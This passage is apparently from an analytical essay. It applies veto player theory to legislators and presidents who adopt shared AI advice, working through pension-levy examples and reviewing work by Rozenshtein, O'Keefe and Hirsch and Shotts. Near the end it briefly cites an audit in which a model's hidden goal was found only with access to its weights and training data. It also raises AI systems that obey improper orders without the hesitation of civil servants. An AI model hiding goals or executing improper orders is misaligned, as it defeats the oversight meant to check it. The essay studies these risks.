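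In *Dynamic Pivotal Politics*, Dziuda and Loeper (2018) find that lawmakers in such a setting vote as if they were more polarised than they are, and that this effect grows when the policy environment is volatile. If frequent updates counted as volatility, they could make the veto players more cautious, which would reduce the jumps in the table. These are mathematical results, and nobody has tested them on officeholders who use AI. The effect also disappears at w = 1, because players who always adopt the same recommendation have no future disagreement to fear.

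### What keeps officeholders apart

#### Voters and parties

Tsebelis notes that voters replace politicians who do not carry out the policies they promised. At w = 0.5, if fear of voters cancels more than a fifth of the House's movement from 2 to 4.5 per cent, the House's effective position is below 4 per cent and it blocks every rise. Party leaders can punish members for drifting sooner than voters can, by withholding support.

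Tsebelis adds that voters also replace politicians whose policies turn out badly. A House convinced that a 2 per cent levy would leave pensions unpaid therefore has an electoral reason to change its position as well as one to keep it. Voters may also be using the same AI systems. The persuasion experiments changed the views of members of the public, and politicians are less bound by a promise when the people who heard it have changed their minds. Parties can spread a change of position as well as prevent one, because members of a disciplined party will follow a leader who takes the advice.

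#### Issues on which advice counts for little

Officeholders probably discount advice most on questions that define their party. Even without that discounting, veto players may be close on one issue and far apart on another. Tsebelis's example is a coalition of social democrats and Christian democrats, who could agree on pensions but not on whether education should be religious or secular. Shared advice might then reshape pension law but not education law.

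But one bill can combine the two issues. Suppose all three players adopt the advice on the levy and want 7 per cent, while a subsidy for religious schools, scored from 0 to 10, stands at 5. The House wants a subsidy of 2, the Senate and the President want 8, and nobody changes position on it. The levy is still 4 per cent, so the House's preferred position is 4.24 from the status quo on the two issues combined. It is only 4 from a bill with a levy of 7 and a subsidy of 6, so the House prefers that bill to no bill. The higher subsidy could not have passed on its own. The House could insist on a separate levy bill, and it would succeed if it controlled the agenda. If the Senate controls the agenda, agreement on the levy also raises the subsidy, even though no one took advice on it.

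#### Separate suppliers

The branches buy their AI systems separately, and a House with its own adviser may continue to block change. At w = 0.5, the House wants more than 4 per cent only if its adviser recommends more than 6 per cent. In general, the recommendation must exceed 2 + 2/w, which is about 4.7 at w = 0.75 and 4 at w = 1. Separate suppliers are therefore a weaker protection when officeholders defer more, because a wider range of recommendations leads the House to support change.

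Advisers from different companies still protect against sudden reversals. Suppose all three players defer completely to their AI systems, but the House's system recommends 6 while the system shared by the Senate and the President recommends 7. The Senate proposes 7 and the House accepts it. When the shared system is updated to recommend 3, the House still wants 6 and accepts nothing below 5, so the levy falls to 5 instead of 3. If the House had set the first levy at 6, the levy would not fall at all. This protection only works if the two companies do not revise their recommendations in the same direction at about the same time.

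### Going around the other veto players

A rival account predicts rapid change without agreement between the branches. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that AI will concentrate power in the presidency. On this view, the president bypasses the other veto players, rather than absorbing them, by changing what the government does without changing the law.

Rozenshtein, whose "TrumpGPT" came up earlier, describes five ways AI could increase presidential power. AI-enabled attacks could justify lasting emergency powers, under which courts usually defer to the president. Automated surveillance could make it possible to enforce every rule. Personalised government messaging could drown out critics. Military and intelligence systems that are secret and that nobody can explain could escape oversight by Congress. Finally, AI systems throughout the agencies could apply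 the president's preferences to decisions that officials now make themselves. This last mechanism would tighten the president's control over the executive branch, while the other four would expand what a president can do.

The levy example illustrates the second mechanism. Suppose the legal rate is 4 per cent, but officials pursue only some of the employers who fail to pay, so the levy brings in as much as a fully enforced rate of 3 per cent would. An AI system that finds every unpaid levy would raise the effective rate to 4 per cent without a vote in any chamber. Rozenshtein's own example is immigration, where a single system could identify everyone who overstays a visa and start proceedings against them all. Congress set many penalties on the assumption that officials would overlook minor cases.

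A president who acts alone, like a court, is safest from being overruled by new legislation when the veto players' positions are far apart, which is when they find it hardest to agree. To reverse the president's action by law, Congress would also need enough votes to override a veto. Shared advice that drew legislators together could make those votes easier to find and leave the president less room to act alone.

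Records of new laws and executive actions should also help distinguish the two accounts. If shared advice is driving change, more bills should pass, with support from players who used to disagree. If the president is bypassing Congress, there should be few new laws and many new executive actions. Executive action could come sooner, since it requires neither a common adviser nor a high advice weight, but it is limited to the discretion that existing law gives the executive. For example, the executive cannot raise a legal rate from 4 to 7 per cent through enforcement.

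Veto player theory already covers bypassing. Tsebelis observes that a president who can call a referendum at will and word the question cancels the ordinary legislative vetoes, because a popular vote overrides them. The president can still lose the vote, as Charles de Gaulle did in 1969 when French voters rejected his proposal.

O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, worries about losing a check that soldiers and civil servants provide without holding a formal veto. They have their own values, must obey the law and can refuse improper orders, while AI systems that replaced them might obey without hesitation. O'Keefe proposes that Congress ban certain kinds of AI in sensitive work, such as criminal investigations and domestic intelligence, unless it passes a law approving the particular system. Agencies could still develop and test systems without approval.

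In Tsebelis's terms, this would make "no deployment" the status quo and require the House, the Senate and normally the President to agree to change it. O'Keefe accepts that a gridlocked Congress might hold back useful systems, and suggests a new research office with separate majority and minority staff to help members judge the proposals. The separate staffs would also matter because, if both chambers assessed a proposed system by asking the AI model that the executive used to write the proposal, their approval might do little to constrain the executive.

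A president might also influence the adviser itself. The Foundation for American Innovation commentary lists ways the executive can put pressure on AI companies, including export licences for chips, antitrust enforcement and Pentagon agreements worth up to $200 million each with four companies. It argues that companies in this position learn to anticipate what the government wants, even when it hasn't asked. If the system recommended the President's own rate of 8 per cent instead of 7, the House would want 5 at w = 0.5 and would accept anything up to 6. The President would then get a levy one point higher, with the other players' consent. In an experiment the commentary cites, auditors found a model's hidden goal only when they had its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data, so outsiders would need more than ordinary access to check for this kind of influence.

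### Is easier change better?

Tsebelis calls himself agnostic about policy stability, because its value depends on whether one likes the status quo. He says a quick response was useful during the oil shocks of the 1970s, but that it is good for governments to be unable to interfere with established civil rights. On this view, whether convergence among advised officeholders is good depends on the laws they inherit and the ones they would adopt.

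In the update example, a person may welcome the first change and oppose the second. An employer who would accept a levy of either 3 or 7 per cent may still find it hard to plan when the rate could switch between them. *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs*, an Inter-American Development Bank paper, describes a common view that countries with more veto players commit to policies more credibly but adapt to shocks less well. Under strong shared advice, a country would adapt quickly, but its promises would last only as long as the adviser's recommendations stayed the same. Tsebelis cites Henisz's finding that investment and growth are higher where governments cannot easily change the rules.

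Too much stability also causes problems. Tsebelis expects coalition governments that cannot act to fall sooner, and presidential systems that cannot solve their problems to be more vulnerable to military takeover. Shared advice could reduce these risks. But he also cites James Madison's argument in *Federalist* No. 62 that a second chamber protects better against harmful schemes the more it differs from the first. Two chambers that make the same mistakes because they consulted the same AI system would provide less of that protection.

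Some disagreement may also improve the laws that do pass. Hirsch and Shotts (2023), in *Veto Players and Policy Development*, drop the assumption that developing a proposal takes no resources. In their model, two rival developers, one on the left and one on the right, can spend resources to raise a proposal's quality, which covers things everyone values, such as lower costs or competent administration. A legislator in the centre picks a proposal, and a veto player on either side can reject it. Each person's payoff is the proposal's quality minus the squared distance between its position and their own.

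In one example, the central legislator is at 0, the veto players are at −1.5 and 1.5, and the developers are at −3 and 3. The status quo is at −1.2 and has no quality, and each unit of quality lowers a developer's payoff by 3. The right-hand developer dislikes the status quo most and, by Hirsch and Shotts's formula, does best by proposing a policy at 0. Moving the policy from −1.2 to 0 raises its squared distance from the left-hand veto player from 0.09 to 2.25, so the developer has to add 2.16 units of quality to win that player's consent. The central legislator then gets a payoff of 2.16, compared with an average of about 1.2 if the developers competed without veto players.

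The veto helps here because the objector is hard, but not impossible, to satisfy. Hirsch and Shotts find that very moderate veto players only dampen competition between developers, and that very extreme ones cause gridlock because no developer will do enough to satisfy them.

If all these actors give a weight of 0.5 to advice that recommends 0, the left-hand veto player moves to −0.75 and needs quality of only 0.36 to accept the same change. The developer still proposes 0, but the law's quality is much lower. AI could also help by lowering the cost of developing good proposals. If the cost of quality fell from 3 to 2.5 and nobody's position moved, the developer would supply quality of 3.15 for a policy at 0.3. With both the lower cost and the shared advice, quality would be about 0.6. In this example, officeholders would gain most from an AI system that helped them write bills without narrowing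 their disagreements.
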